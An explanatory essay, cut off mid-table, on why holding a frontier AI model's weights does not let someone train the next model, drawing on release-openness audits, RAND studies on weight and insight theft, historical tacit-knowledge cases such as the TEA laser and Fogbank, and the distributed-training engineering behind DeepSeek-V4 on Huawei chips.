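# Why having a frontier AI model's weights does not give the ability to train the next one

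## What a weight file holds and what training the next model takes

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and estimates how likely each possible next piece of text is. Models differ mostly in their weights, the numbers they learn in training. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. Anyone with the weight file and enough suitable chips can run the model and adapt it with some further training.

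Outsiders can get a model's weights when the developer publishes them or when secret weights leak. The Chinese model families Qwen, Kimi, DeepSeek and GLM are open-weight, meaning that anyone may download the weights, usually without the training data or the full training code. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 study by the US research organisation RAND, reports at least one leak, perhaps two, that permanently gave outsiders a leading model of the day. Either way, the new holder has a finished model, possibly one at the frontier, the level of the most capable models at that date. Whether the holder can go on to train a better one depends on what else the original developer had.

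### How training produces the weights

Training begins with random numbers in place of the weights. In pretraining, the first and usually longest stage, the model works through an enormous body of text cut into tokens (words or parts of words) and predicts each token from the ones before it. The training software measures the average error, called the loss:

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

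Here $\theta$ stands for all the weights, $x_t$ for the token at position $t$, and $p_\theta$ for the probability the model gave to that token. The loss falls as the model gives higher probability to the text that came next. Kaplan (2026) describes the loss in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* as a measure of how well a raw pretrained model can compress the information in text. Researchers often quote the loss as perplexity, which is $e^L$.

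After each batch of text, a procedure called the optimizer nudges every weight in the direction that lowers the loss. Adam, a widely used optimizer, does this with two running averages for each weight, one of the gradient $g$ (how steeply the loss rises as that weight rises) and one of its square:

$$m \leftarrow \beta_1 m + (1-\beta_1)g, \qquad v \leftarrow \beta_2 v + (1-\beta_2)g^2, \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{v}+\epsilon}$$

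The step size is $\eta$, the constants $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ set how quickly older values fade from the averages, and $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. The formula omits a small correction for the first steps. The averages $m$ and $v$ are part of the training run and aren't needed to run the finished model.

A freshly pretrained model is good at continuing text but not much use as an assistant until it goes through post-training. In reinforcement learning, the most prominent part of post-training, the model generates many attempts at a task, a program or another model scores them, and the optimizer makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. Kaplan says this stage teaches the model to solve science problems, write code, and be a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, among other things. The research group Epoch AI describes training for reasoning as a pipeline of several stages, which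 typically combines reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning (further training on example answers). Each stage has its own data, settings and scoring programs, while the weight file holds the numbers as they were when the last stage ended.

### What a release includes and what stays behind

By then the lab has accumulated a good deal besides the weights.

| Item | What it is for | In an ordinary open-weight release? |
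|---|---|---|
| Weights | Running and adapting the model | Yes |
| Architecture settings | The number, size and arrangement of the model's layers | Yes |
| Tokenizer | Cutting text into the tokens the model expects | Yes |
| Optimizer state | Resuming the run where it stopped | Usually not |
| Training data | Repeating or improving the training | Usually not |
| Data-processing code | Collecting, filtering and mixing the text | Usually not |
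| Training code | Spreading the work over many chips and updating the weights | Usually not |
| Logs and failed experiments | Knowing what went wrong and which ideas did not work | Usually not |
| Internal tests | Telling whether a change made the model better | Usually not |
| Cluster operating tools | Finding faulty machines and restarting the run | Usually not |

Developers include the architecture settings and the tokenizer with the weights because the weights are useless without them. Often, the only other thing they include is inference code, which runs the model. Meta's Llama models, for example, come with inference code but no training code, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

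Open-weight releases usually disclose little about pretraining. *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) checked the documents behind 41 model releases against 24 yes-or-no criteria. The 27 open-weight releases met 5.19 criteria on average, and the 14 fully open ones met 16.07. Part of that gap comes from the grouping itself, because releases were classified partly by whether they gave access to code and data. Of the 27 open-weight releases, 23 gave the size of the training data, five explained how the developer acquired it, and none gave its composition by subject area. None gave access to the training code or enough information to replicate the data. Fourteen stated why the developer processed the data as it did, but only six met the criterion on processing techniques.

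Later releases do not reliably disclose more. DeepSeek's successive entries scored 6, 6, 6, 5, 4 and 3. A report could score zero on a criterion and still disclose something relevant to it. Some reports, for example, gave a count of chip-hours but fell short of the requirement on compute. The audit covered only pretraining documents and did not cover failed experiments or cluster tools.

A few projects whose models are not at the frontier publish nearly everything, which makes it easier to see what other releases omit. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), a Swiss model, comes with its training and evaluation code, its datasets and its major intermediate checkpoints, which are copies saved during training. *OPEN-1B* (2026) adds a checkpoint for every 100 training steps. The release behind *SwaFlow* (2026), a study of an experimental kind of language model, includes 386 full training states and the order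 in which the model saw the data, so an outsider can resume training from any of those points. For each weight, a full state commonly holds a four-byte copy and two four-byte averages, or twelve bytes in all, compared with two bytes in the file that people download.

The optimizer state is probably the least serious omission. Someone who fine-tunes a downloaded model can restart the averages from scratch, and someone who trains a new model with a different architecture starts from new random weights anyway. The old weights can't be used directly in that new model, but it can train on the old model's outputs, a method called distillation. The old weights can also serve as the base for more post-training.

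Failed experiments are a bigger loss, and even broad definitions of openness tend to omit them. *The Model Openness Framework* (2024), a classification from the Linux Foundation, lists 17 key components of a complete release, from datasets and preprocessing code to sample outputs, but none covers experiments that did not work. Several of the same components appear in *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024). Yet experiments take up much of the effort of developing a model. In Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, final training runs used a small share of research and development compute at all three companies studied, OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai. Most of the compute went to work that shaped decisions about the model but did not produce its weights.

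### Written secrets, infrastructure and tacit knowledge

The missing items differ in how a newcomer could get hold of them, and it helps to sort them by that.

Written secrets, such as the training code, data mixture, settings and logs, are codified knowledge, which means they exist as documents or code that others can use without the people who produced them. A spy can copy them, an employee can leak them, and a company can publish them. Developers clearly think they have such secrets. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, had the right to redact non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It removed most of the evidence that METR, an outside evaluator, had found most informative, and described its aim as removing information "that could accelerate other AI developers." Anthropic is an interested party, but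 such a redaction makes sense only if a rival could learn something useful from reading the removed material.

Infrastructure means the chips, the network between them, the power supply, and the software and staff that keep it all running. A thief cannot steal it by copying files. A newcomer with money can buy or rent much of it, subject to supply and export controls, but then has to make it work. Raw training data partly belongs in this category because developers often scrape it from public sources or buy it from commercial aggregators, as RAND noted in 2024. The code that turns the raw text into a good training set is a written secret.

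Tacit knowledge is know-how that people use but have not written down or cannot write down. For example, an engineer may correctly suspect that a training run is going wrong because of the data rather than the hardware, but struggle to explain how they could tell. A newcomer gets this knowledge mainly by hiring people who have it or by doing the work and making the mistakes. It has been studied better in older technologies than in AI.

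These differences matter because a rival would overcome each barrier by different means and at a different speed. An intruder could steal a lab's entire code repository in a single breach, but would not gain its computing cluster or its engineers. Better computer security protects written secrets but does not stop a rival from hiring the people who wrote them.

Many items fall into more than one category. A training recipe can exist as code, as internal documentation and in its developers' memories. A tool for restarting failed runs is code, so it is easy to copy, but its developers wrote it for one cluster, and it may need so much rework on another that the copy saves little effort. A failed experiment may leave a readable log but no written record of why the team gave up on the idea.

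### Using a model and building one

A second RAND study, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), distinguishes stealing a model from stealing know-how. It defines "algorithmic insights" as the techniques, methods and design know-how that materially improve AI systems. The definition includes both the conceptual idea and its practical implementation, but excludes weights, raw datasets and compute. According to the study, a weight file gives a thief "immediate, deployable capability" because the thief can run the model, fine-tune it and profit from it without further research. An insight produces nothing immediately, but it gives the thief a "generative advantage" that can be applied to one model after another and adapted to different hardware.

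One example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a post-training method that uses people's preferences between answers to make a model more helpful. Someone who stole the core of this method before it was published would have had no model to deploy, but could have used it to improve every language model they trained from then on.

This fits with the earlier RAND study, even though that study focused on protecting weights. Drawing on interviews with 32 experts, RAND argued in 2024 that weights are the culmination of the expensive inputs to training, which are compute, data and algorithmic improvements. A thief who has the weights needs only two more things to misuse the model: the computing power to run it and its architecture, which is small enough for an engineer to remember and may be deducible from the structure of the weights. Someone without the weights would need all the original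 inputs to reproduce them. Having the weights therefore lets someone skip those inputs for this model, but not for the next one. Access to weights can still reveal some of the methods used to produce them, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note.

In this account, a stolen training recipe offers the generative advantage only to an actor with enough compute, data and engineering talent to carry it out. An actor without those could still sell the recipe to someone better equipped, or use it to close one specific gap. The value of an insight therefore varies with who receives it, much more than the value of a weight file does.

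The condition is plausible, but the study did not test it. Its expert evidence came from a San Francisco workshop in May 2025 with 20 participants, ten in person and ten through written submissions, and from follow-up interviews with eight experts. Most participants were security specialists; the list of expertise has one entry each for AI research and AI safety. They rated how feasible various kinds of theft were and how well defences would work. Nobody asked them to estimate how long a thief would need to turn a recipe into a model, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues state that they did not try to quantify the impact of particular thefts. Their term covers both written secrets and tacit knowledge, so the study does not show how much of the generative advantage a thief could copy onto a drive.

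### Secrets short enough to pass on in conversation

Some people in the industry think a lot of this knowledge could leak. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the Council on Foreign Relations in March 2025 that there are "$100 million secrets that are a few lines of code" (CFR transcript, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*). He was asking for government help against industrial espionage, which gave him a reason to stress the danger, but participants in the RAND workshop said much the same. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong relation between an insight's value and how easy it is to protect. Some insights take tens of thousands of lines of code to implement, while others, including the attention mechanism at the core of the transformer (the architecture behind most current language models), could leak through an overheard phone call.

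This is a real objection to any claim that frontier know-how is hard to transfer in general. It is strongest for post-training, where methods often take little compute to apply. A small team with one clever technique can improve a good open-weight model without a large cluster, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues single out post-training and running-time techniques for this reason.

The objection is weaker for training a new frontier model, because that takes many ideas and one stolen secret supplies only one of them. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogues 36 pretraining innovations in two models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. A secret's value also depends on how much the buyer spends on training. A trick that saves a tenth of the compute is worth $100 million to a lab that spends $1 billion on training, and $100,000 to a lab that spends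 $1 million.

DeepSeek had a lot of hardware, even though it is the usual example of clever methods making up for a shortage of chips. The company reported that the final training run of DeepSeek-V3 cost $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and experiments. Outside analysts cited by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues put the company's total hardware spending at well over $500 million.

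## What earlier technologies show about know-how that cannot be written down

The claim that experts cannot write down everything they know goes back to Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist turned philosopher. In *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), he argued that "we can know more than we can tell." For example, people can pick out a familiar face in a crowd but usually can't explain how they do it.

Writing down a rule may not help either. In an earlier book, *Personal Knowledge* (1958), Polanyi gave the rule that keeps a cyclist upright. A cyclist who starts to tip over steers toward the side of the fall. For small angles, the curvature $\kappa$ of the turn depends on the angle of imbalance $\theta$ and the speed $v$:

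$$\kappa \propto \frac{\theta}{v^2}$$

Almost no cyclist knows this formula, and a beginner who memorises it will still fall off.

In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), Harry Collins, a sociologist who has spent decades watching scientists try to copy each other's experiments, divides tacit knowledge into three kinds. Relational tacit knowledge could be put into words, but people leave it unsaid because they are keeping secrets or don't realise that the listener lacks it. An engineer might omit a step from her instructions because everyone in her own laboratory does it automatically. Somatic tacit knowledge depends on the body, as in balancing on a bicycle. A fast enough machine could apply Polanyi's formula, but a human rider can't calculate in time. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a society, and individuals pick it up by living in it. Cycling through traffic takes this kind of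 knowledge, because the right move depends on what local drivers expect.

Training an AI model involves little manual skill, so somatic knowledge probably matters least. Relational knowledge is the easiest kind to pass on, but a newcomer has to know what to ask.

### A laser that nobody built from the literature

In *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) followed the TEA laser, a new kind of gas laser, from laboratory to laboratory. A Canadian defence laboratory had it working early in 1968, kept it classified for two years and announced it in January 1970. The equipment cost only £500 to £2,000, much of it for items that any laser laboratory would own, and someone who had already built the simpler version could build another in a few days.

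In the summer of 1971 Collins found seven British laboratories, two government and five university, that had built a TEA laser or were trying to. He interviewed scientists at all seven, and later at the North American laboratories that had supplied them with information. The builders could consult journal articles, preprints and internal reports. Several had tried to build the laser from written sources alone, but nobody Collins spoke to had succeeded that way. The laboratories that succeeded had each learned from a laboratory that already had a working laser, through visits, phone calls or exchanges of staff. In four of the twelve transfers of information that Collins mapped, someone spent a period at the source laboratory.

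Ordinary secrecy is part of the explanation. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that a published article contains enough information to prove the achievement but never enough for anyone else to repeat it. British universities also saw each other as competitors, and some scientists answered visitors' questions truthfully but volunteered nothing.

But openness would not have solved everything, because the successful builders did not fully understand their own lasers. Collins gives an example in Physics Today's *Q&A*. Even a correct circuit diagram does not show distances, so someone working from one would naturally put the big, heavy capacitor on the bench. The wire to the top electrode was then too long, which made its inductance too high, and the laser did not work. Someone who had visited another laboratory would have seen the metal frame that held the capacitor close to the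 electrode.

Written instructions could also make the job look harder than it was. For one version of the laser, the source laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the electrodes had to be machined very precisely. One laboratory found such precise machining impossible. Another British laboratory filed its electrodes roughly to shape from templates, an American one used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. Collins estimated that cooperation over the electrodes could have saved perhaps six months and £2,000.

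He also heard of two attempts to learn from a person who had all the details but had never built the laser. Both failed.

The study is small, and Collins admitted that he had picked a case well suited to his argument, because the field was new and much of the skill was visible in the apparatus. He also did not claim that contact was strictly necessary. A British government laboratory and a French one were no more than six months behind the Canadians on the more advanced version. The literature also improved, and a later article included scale drawings and manufacturers' part numbers, but an American laboratory that set out to follow it began by phoning its authors to check the tolerances. By then two Canadian firms were manufacturing the laser, and a British laboratory bought one after its own attempt failed.

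### Twenty years of failing to measure a crystal

In a later case, the scientists already had a fairly good written account of the method. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) studies measurements of sapphire's quality factor, or Q. A material with a high Q keeps ringing for a long time after it is set vibrating, and physicists building gravitational-wave detectors wanted mirrors made of such a material. For about 20 years, a team at Moscow State University had reported values of up to 400 million. Groups at Caltech, Stanford, Perth and Glasgow tried to match this, but nobody outside Moscow got above about 50 million before the summer of 1999.

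The experimenter hangs a sapphire cylinder in a loop of thread inside a vacuum chamber, makes it vibrate and records how fast the vibration fades. Friction in the thread or its clamp drains energy, so a mistake nearly always makes the vibration fade too quickly.

In the summer of 1998 the Glasgow physicists spent a week in Moscow, and a Russian colleague then spent a week in Glasgow. Neither visit produced a high reading. The Glasgow team then tried 20 different suspensions on a crystal he had left behind, before learning from him that it was a poor specimen. In June 1999, after another week working together, they got a reading above 100 million. One of the Glasgow physicists later repeated the measurement at Stanford with no Russian present.

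The Glasgow group had learned to use a much shorter thread, made of fine silk instead of steel piano wire, and to spend half as long pumping out the chamber, which allowed many more trial runs. The thread needed the right amount of grease, which their Russian visitor, a physicist, sometimes supplied by running it behind his ear. Most of all, the group's leader said, they learned patience. They used to accept a value after getting it several times in one morning, whereas their visitor kept making tiny adjustments for days.

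Some of this was already in print. A 1985 book by the Moscow team mentioned that a fatty film on the thread was important, and it included a diagram with a very short thread, but a reader could easily have taken the diagram as schematic. Much of what people learned from the visits was which published details to take literally and how much care each one deserved. Collins calls one version of this problem "mismatched salience", in which the expert doesn't realise what the visitor needs to hear and the visitor doesn't know what to ask.

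The visits also gave the Glasgow team a reason to keep trying through months of failure, because a few days in Moscow had convinced them that the Russian results were real. The case is good but imperfect evidence that contact speeds up copying, because an Australian group mentioned its own independent replication in July 1999, only a month after Glasgow's success.

### Weapons programmes that started with someone else's design

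Lasers and crystals are small projects. *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) is the best-known study of something closer in scale to frontier AI. The fuller evidence below comes from a slightly reworded version of the article in MacKenzie's essay collection *Knowing Machines*.

MacKenzie and Spinardi begin with the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos, which designed the first atomic bombs. Many physicists assumed that the design would be easy once they had the nuclear material. In The Independent, MacKenzie and Spinardi recall that the physicist Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join the laboratory because its task would be too simple. The first plan provided for 43 people, including five secretaries. Less than three years later, the technical staff was about 3,000. The physics was already reasonably well understood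 at the start, and most of the extra people worked on practical engineering.

The second kind of evidence comes from interviews with nearly fifty current and retired staff of weapons laboratories. By the late 1980s designers had decades of test data and simulation programs of up to a million lines, but they said they still needed judgment to know which outputs to trust. New designers took about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to become fully trained. One designer had tried to put everything into a classified textbook and failed because, he said, the subject was "too dynamic." Many interviewees opposed a ban on nuclear testing, which gave them a reason to stress the limits of written knowledge. But the minority who favoured a ban did not deny the role of judgment, and neither did the laboratories' computing specialists.

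The third kind is the record of countries that came later. The dates in this table are approximate.

| Programme | What it had from an earlier programme | Start | First test | Years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Nothing | 1942 | 1945 | 3 |
| Soviet Union | A detailed description of the US design, supplied by a spy | 1945 | 1949 | 4 |
| Britain | A manual written from memory, and people who had worked at Los Alamos | 1947 | 1952 | 5 |
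| France | No known design | 1955 | 1960 | 5 |
| China | Soviet training and some data, but no design to copy | 1955 | 1964 | 9 |

The Soviet and British teams both tried to copy the American bomb, and both redid much of the original work. The Soviet project's leader said the stolen information did not substantially reduce the number of experiments. British planners had expected all of atomic energy research to need fewer than 400 staff, but by 1952 the programme had more than 5,000 non-industrial staff, over 1,000 of them working on weapons. Pakistan later took several years to master a crucial part of a proven design that US officials said came from China.

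This is fairly strong evidence that documents are not enough, but weaker evidence for the value of experienced people. Britain had both a manual and more than twenty veterans of Los Alamos, and still took a year longer than the Soviet Union, which had only documents. MacKenzie and Spinardi attribute this partly to money and partly to other government departments that would not release skilled staff. They also warn against reading much into the durations, because every country in the table had to produce its own nuclear material, a far larger job than designing the weapon. People in the later programmes also had the advantage of knowing, without needing any documents, that a bomb could be built. As far as is known, every later programme's first test succeeded.

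From the mid-1970s, Iraq tried to develop nuclear weapons by collecting technical literature and computer programs and buying specialised equipment from Western companies. By 1991 it still had no weapon. An Israeli air raid in 1981 had set it back, but MacKenzie and Spinardi also blame a shortage of skilled people who could make the purchases work together.

In "Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons," Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi conclude that if nuclear weapons design stopped for long enough, perhaps two generations, the skill could die out with the people who had it. Even with all the old documents, a later government would have to do something closer to reinventing the weapon than copying it. MacKenzie and Spinardi qualify this in several ways, noting for example that people would still know the task was feasible and that the civilian nuclear industry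 would keep some of the relevant skills alive.

### Fogbank, and skill held by organisations

Something like this loss has happened on a small scale. Fogbank is a classified material used in some US nuclear warheads. The United States made it in the 1980s, then ended production and dismantled the factory except for a small pilot plant. In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) began a programme to refurbish the W76 warhead and needed more Fogbank.

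According to GAO, the auditor of the US Congress, the agency had kept few records of how to make Fogbank, and almost all the staff who knew had retired or left. The agency identified this at the start as one of the programme's highest risks. Even so, the new factory opened about a year late, the agency spent $69 million on production problems, and the first refurbished warhead was delayed from September 2007 to September 2008.

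The agency disputes part of this account. In its answers, reproduced in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), it denies having lost the recipe but concedes that retirements made the work harder. The War Zone's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes* describes a 2009 article in a Los Alamos journal, according to which the agency had lost virtually all its institutional knowledge of the material. The Los Alamos article also attributes the new product's quality problems partly to a modern cleaning step, which removed an impurity that the old process had left in. The impurity turned out to be essential. The original workers had not known this, so better record-keeping might not have prevented the problem.

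Fogbank is still a mixed case. GAO attributed much of the delay to poor management, including an unrealistic construction schedule and a failure to use the pilot plant as planned. NNSA also recovered the skill, with successful production from spring 2008, though it lost time and money in the process.

Management is also the main theme of Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), a history of state and terrorist weapons programmes. She argues that qualified scientists and good documents did not guarantee results, and that progress depended heavily on whether managers kept teams together and let them talk to one another. Some programmes isolated groups of staff to protect secrets, which also stopped colleagues from learning from each other's mistakes. Her account explains how an institution can employ the right experts and still lack the skill. However, there are only a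 few such programmes to compare, and political and financial problems also hampered several of them, so it is hard to say how much of any failure came from poor organisation.

### Is it tacit, or has nobody bothered to write it down?

The economists Robin Cowan, Paul David and Dominique Foray doubt that much knowledge is inherently tacit. In *The Explicit Economics of Knowledge Codification and Tacitness* (2000), they argue that whether people write something down depends mostly on costs and benefits. If few others need the knowledge, or if it will soon be out of date, nobody writes a manual. They also point out that a group may have learned its manual so thoroughly that nobody mentions it any more, and an outsider may wrongly conclude that it never existed.

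Much of the evidence above fits their view. Once someone noticed that the length of the laser's wire mattered, anyone could have written it on the diagram. The same is true of the short thread and the Fogbank impurity. Collins himself lists several ways that difficult procedures become routine. For example, scientists come to understand what they were doing and can then explain it, or somebody builds the procedure into equipment that needs no special skill. He also suggests that papers report how many attempts a result took, so readers know how long to persevere.

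The economists' argument doesn't remove the delay, because somebody has to discover that the wire matters before anyone can write it down, and by then the leading laboratory may be working on something else. Collins argues that as long as a science keeps developing, new experiments will keep passing through a stage in which nobody fully understands them. For a newcomer, knowledge that nobody has written down yet is just as unavailable as knowledge that nobody ever could. A company that competes on its methods also has little reason to explain them to outsiders.

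Roger Brent and Greg McKelvey raise a newer objection in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (RAND, 2025). The blog post *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026) summarises their case. They argue that so-called tacit knowledge consists of separate capabilities, each of which people can put into words, and that AI models may be able to supply those words. They therefore want safety assessments to stop treating it as a dependable barrier. Their evidence is one historical case of a person who learned a demanding process without formal training, and their own exchanges with AI models from late 2024. That is thin support for a general claim, but models have improved a great deal since then.

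The objection is strongest where the problem is mismatched salience. An adviser who was always available and could see the beginner's work might well have spotted the long wire. The objection is weaker where no document contains the crucial fact, as with the impurity in Fogbank. An AI model that has only read about a procedure is in much the same position as the people who had all the details of the TEA laser but had never built one. AI agents that can run their own experiments are in a better position, since they can learn from failures as the original builders did.

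### Four predictions for AI training

If these older cases are a good guide, four things should also hold for AI.

1. **Documents alone are not enough.** A team that has the complete recipe and code for a frontier model, but has never trained a large one, should run into many of the problems that the original developer has already solved. If a well-funded team of beginners matched a recent frontier model on its first serious attempt, using only documents and code, that would count heavily against the prediction.

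2. **Contact with experienced people speeds up copying.** Of two companies with similar chips and money, the one that hires people who have trained frontier models should waste fewer runs and catch up sooner. The laser and sapphire studies support this better than the weapons programmes do. It will be hard to test cleanly in AI, because companies that can attract such people usually have more chips and money as well.

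3. **Unused skill decays.** A lab that stops doing large training runs, or loses the team that did them, should have trouble repeating its own earlier results even though it still owns the code. The historical evidence here is thinner, with Fogbank as the main example. AI hardware and methods also change so quickly that old skill may become obsolete before anyone has time to forget it.

4. **Skill gets built into instruments that others can buy.** Laboratories that could not build a TEA laser were soon able to order one. In AI the instruments would mostly be software and rented computing services, and work that once took a specialist should become routine for customers. Newcomers would then find it steadily easier to train a model like last year's, while the newest methods stayed with the people who were still working them out.

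## Fitting the training software to the hardware

Much of the software that makes thousands of chips work together to train one model is public, but it runs well only on the kinds of chip and model its developers designed it for. A team that changes either one has to redo part of the engineering work.

### Why one chip is not enough

The open-weight model DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion weights and was trained on 33 trillion tokens, according to DeepSeek-AI's technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). At two bytes each, the weights take up 3.2 terabytes. Training them all with the Adam optimizer would take roughly another 19 terabytes, at twelve bytes per weight. Huawei's Ascend 910C, an AI chip, has 64 gigabytes of memory, so holding those 19 terabytes alone would take about 300 chips. The intermediate results produced during training would need still more memory.

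Time is an even bigger problem. The usual estimate of the arithmetic in a training run is

$$C \approx 6\,N\,D$$

where $D$ is the number of training tokens and $N$ is the number of active weights, meaning those that take part in processing any one token. DeepSeek-V4-Pro is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks, called experts, so only 49 billion of its weights are active. The six has a simple origin. Reading a token takes one multiplication and one addition per active weight, and working out the gradients takes about twice as much again. The formula leaves out the cost of comparing tokens with each other in the attention layers, which grows with the length of the text.

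For DeepSeek-V4-Pro the estimate comes to

$$6 \times (49 \times 10^9) \times (33 \times 10^{12}) \approx 9.7 \times 10^{24} \text{ operations}$$

A single chip doing $10^{15}$ operations a second without a pause would need about 307 years.

### Four ways to divide the work

Data parallelism gives each group of chips its own copy of the model and a different share of the batch. At the end of every step, the groups exchange gradients and add them up so that all the copies make the same update. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's largest batches held 94.4 million tokens, so its training run needed at least 350,000 of these exchanges. In each one, groups that finish early have to wait for the slowest.

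Tensor parallelism splits individual weight matrices across several chips, each of which does part of every multiplication. The chips have to combine their partial results inside every layer before they can continue. This requires very fast links, so engineers normally use tensor parallelism only among a few neighbouring chips.

Pipeline parallelism works like an assembly line. Each chip, or small group of chips, holds a block of consecutive layers and passes its output to the next block, and the gradients later travel back the other way. There is less to send than in tensor parallelism, but the last block has nothing to do until the first piece of work arrives, and the line also takes time to empty at the end. Engineers call this idle time the bubble. If the line has $p$ equally fast stages and the batch is cut into $m$ pieces, the bubble takes up this share of the time:

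$$\frac{p-1}{m+p-1}$$

With eight pipeline stages and each batch split into 32 pieces, the chips are idle 18% of the time. Giving each chip two shorter blocks from different parts of the model, instead of one long block, cuts the idle time to about 10% but doubles the number of transfers between chips.

Expert parallelism places the experts of a mixture-of-experts model on different chips. In each layer of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a component called the router picks six of 384 experts for each token, and a shared expert processes every token. The chips then send the token's data to the chips that hold those six experts and collect the results. If the router picks a few experts much more often than the others, the chips that hold them fall behind and the rest have to wait.

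Large runs usually combine several of these methods, and the best combination depends on the chips' memory, the speed of the links between them and the shape of the model. A new model can require a different combination, even on the same chips. For example, DeepSeek replaced the Adam optimizer with Muon for most of V4's weights. Adam updates each weight separately, so engineers can cut a matrix anywhere and spread the pieces over many chips. Muon needs the gradient of the whole matrix, so DeepSeek had to devise a new way to assign whole matrices to chips while keeping the chips' loads roughly equal.

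DeepSeek also changed how V4's layers pass information to each other, which increased both memory use and the traffic between pipeline stages. After more engineering, the change made a pipeline stage take 6.7% longer. Anyone who downloads V4 can see the new connections between layers, but not the training code that reduced their overhead.

### Measuring the waste

Engineers commonly measure the efficiency of a training setup by its model FLOPs utilization, or MFU. This is the share of the chips' peak arithmetic speed that goes into the model's own computation:

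$$\text{MFU} = \frac{6N \times \text{tokens processed per second}}{\text{number of chips} \times \text{peak operations per second per chip}}$$

A chip can be busy all the time and still have a low MFU. Many training setups save memory by throwing away intermediate results and computing them again later, for example, and MFU doesn't count the repeated work. It also doesn't count time that a chip spends moving data around or waiting for other chips. The time for one training step has four parts:

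$$T_{\text{step}} = T_{\text{computation}} + T_{\text{exposed communication}} + T_{\text{bubble}} + T_{\text{idle}}$$

Communication is "exposed" when the chip has no computation to do in the meantime. If the software has a chip send one set of data while it works on another, the communication does not lengthen the step.

### When communication is free

DeepSeek worked out when this is possible for expert parallelism. Suppose a chip can do $C$ operations per second (a different $C$ from the one above) and its link can carry $B$ bytes per second. Computation takes at least as long as communication if

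$$\frac{C}{B} \le \frac{\text{operations needed}}{\text{bytes sent}}$$

The right-hand side depends on the model. Let $h$ be the number of values that represent a token between layers, and let $d$ be the inner width of an expert. In DeepSeek-V4-Pro, $h$ is 7,168 and $d$ is 3,072. Each expert has three weight matrices of size $h \times d$. Passing a token through one of them takes $2hd$ operations (a multiplication and an addition per weight), so all three take $6hd$. The chip receives the token as $h$ one-byte numbers and sends the result back as $h$ two-byte numbers, which makes $3h$ bytes. So

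$$\frac{C}{B} \le \frac{6hd}{3h} = 2d = 6{,}144 \text{ operations per byte}$$

Each gigabyte per second of bandwidth therefore covers the communication of a chip that does 6.1 trillion operations per second. A chip that does $10^{15}$ operations per second needs about 163 gigabytes per second, and a faster link would help little with this part of the work.

The token width $h$ cancels out, so the limit depends only on the inner width of the experts. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the smaller model in the same family, has experts with an inner width of 2,048, which lowers the limit to 4,096 operations per byte. The same chip would then need a link 1.5 times as fast, about 244 gigabytes per second. A lab that wants many small experts therefore has to pay for a faster network or accept some waiting, which gives a lab with slow links a reason to choose wider experts.

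Based on the same calculation, DeepSeek advises chip makers to aim for such balance points instead of adding bandwidth without limit. It also recommends more headroom in the power supply, because a chip that computes, reads memory and communicates at once may hit its power limit and slow down.

Meeting the condition only makes the overlap possible, and DeepSeek still had to write software that divides the experts into small groups, so that a chip computes with one group while it receives tokens for the next and sends off finished results. On both Nvidia and Huawei chips, finished models ran 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast with this method as with strong alternatives that lacked it, and up to 1.96 times as fast where quick responses mattered most. But the version DeepSeek released with the report was written in CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, so someone with Huawei chips could read how the method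 worked but could not simply run the code.

### The Shenzhen team that had the weights, the report and a recipe

In June 2026 a team that included Huawei and three research institutions in Shenzhen announced that it had post-trained DeepSeek-V4-Pro on Ascend 910C chips. Feng (2026), in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China's AI self-reliance*, reported that the cluster had at least 1,000 chips, citing the Shenzhen government. The team's account, *SLAI T-Rex* (Li, Luo, Sun and colleagues, 2026), records how well the training ran before the engineers improved it.

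The team had DeepSeek's weights and technical report, as well as open-source training recipes. With those recipes, it reached a model FLOPs utilization (MFU) of 11.67%. Communication took up 52% of the chips' running time: 25% for tensor and data parallelism together, 19% for pipeline transfers and just under 8% for expert parallelism.

So the expert traffic that DeepSeek had worked hard to hide was the smallest of these overheads on this cluster, which has very fast links between chips. Copying DeepSeek's setup would probably have made things worse. The team considered DualPipeV, a version of DeepSeek's pipeline schedule whose main advantage is hiding that traffic, but it would have roughly doubled the weights and gradients on each chip, and memory use already peaked at 52 to 55 of the available 64 gigabytes. The team instead chose the schedule with several shorter blocks per chip, because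 it shrinks the bubble without needing as much memory.

The rest of the work consisted of separate repairs, many of them to kernels, the small programs that a chip runs one after another. An AI agent helped to tune some of the kernels. The table lists the main repairs.

| Problem | What the team did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Limited memory made four-way tensor parallelism necessary | Used two-way splitting for attention and kept each expert whole | Less combining of partial results |
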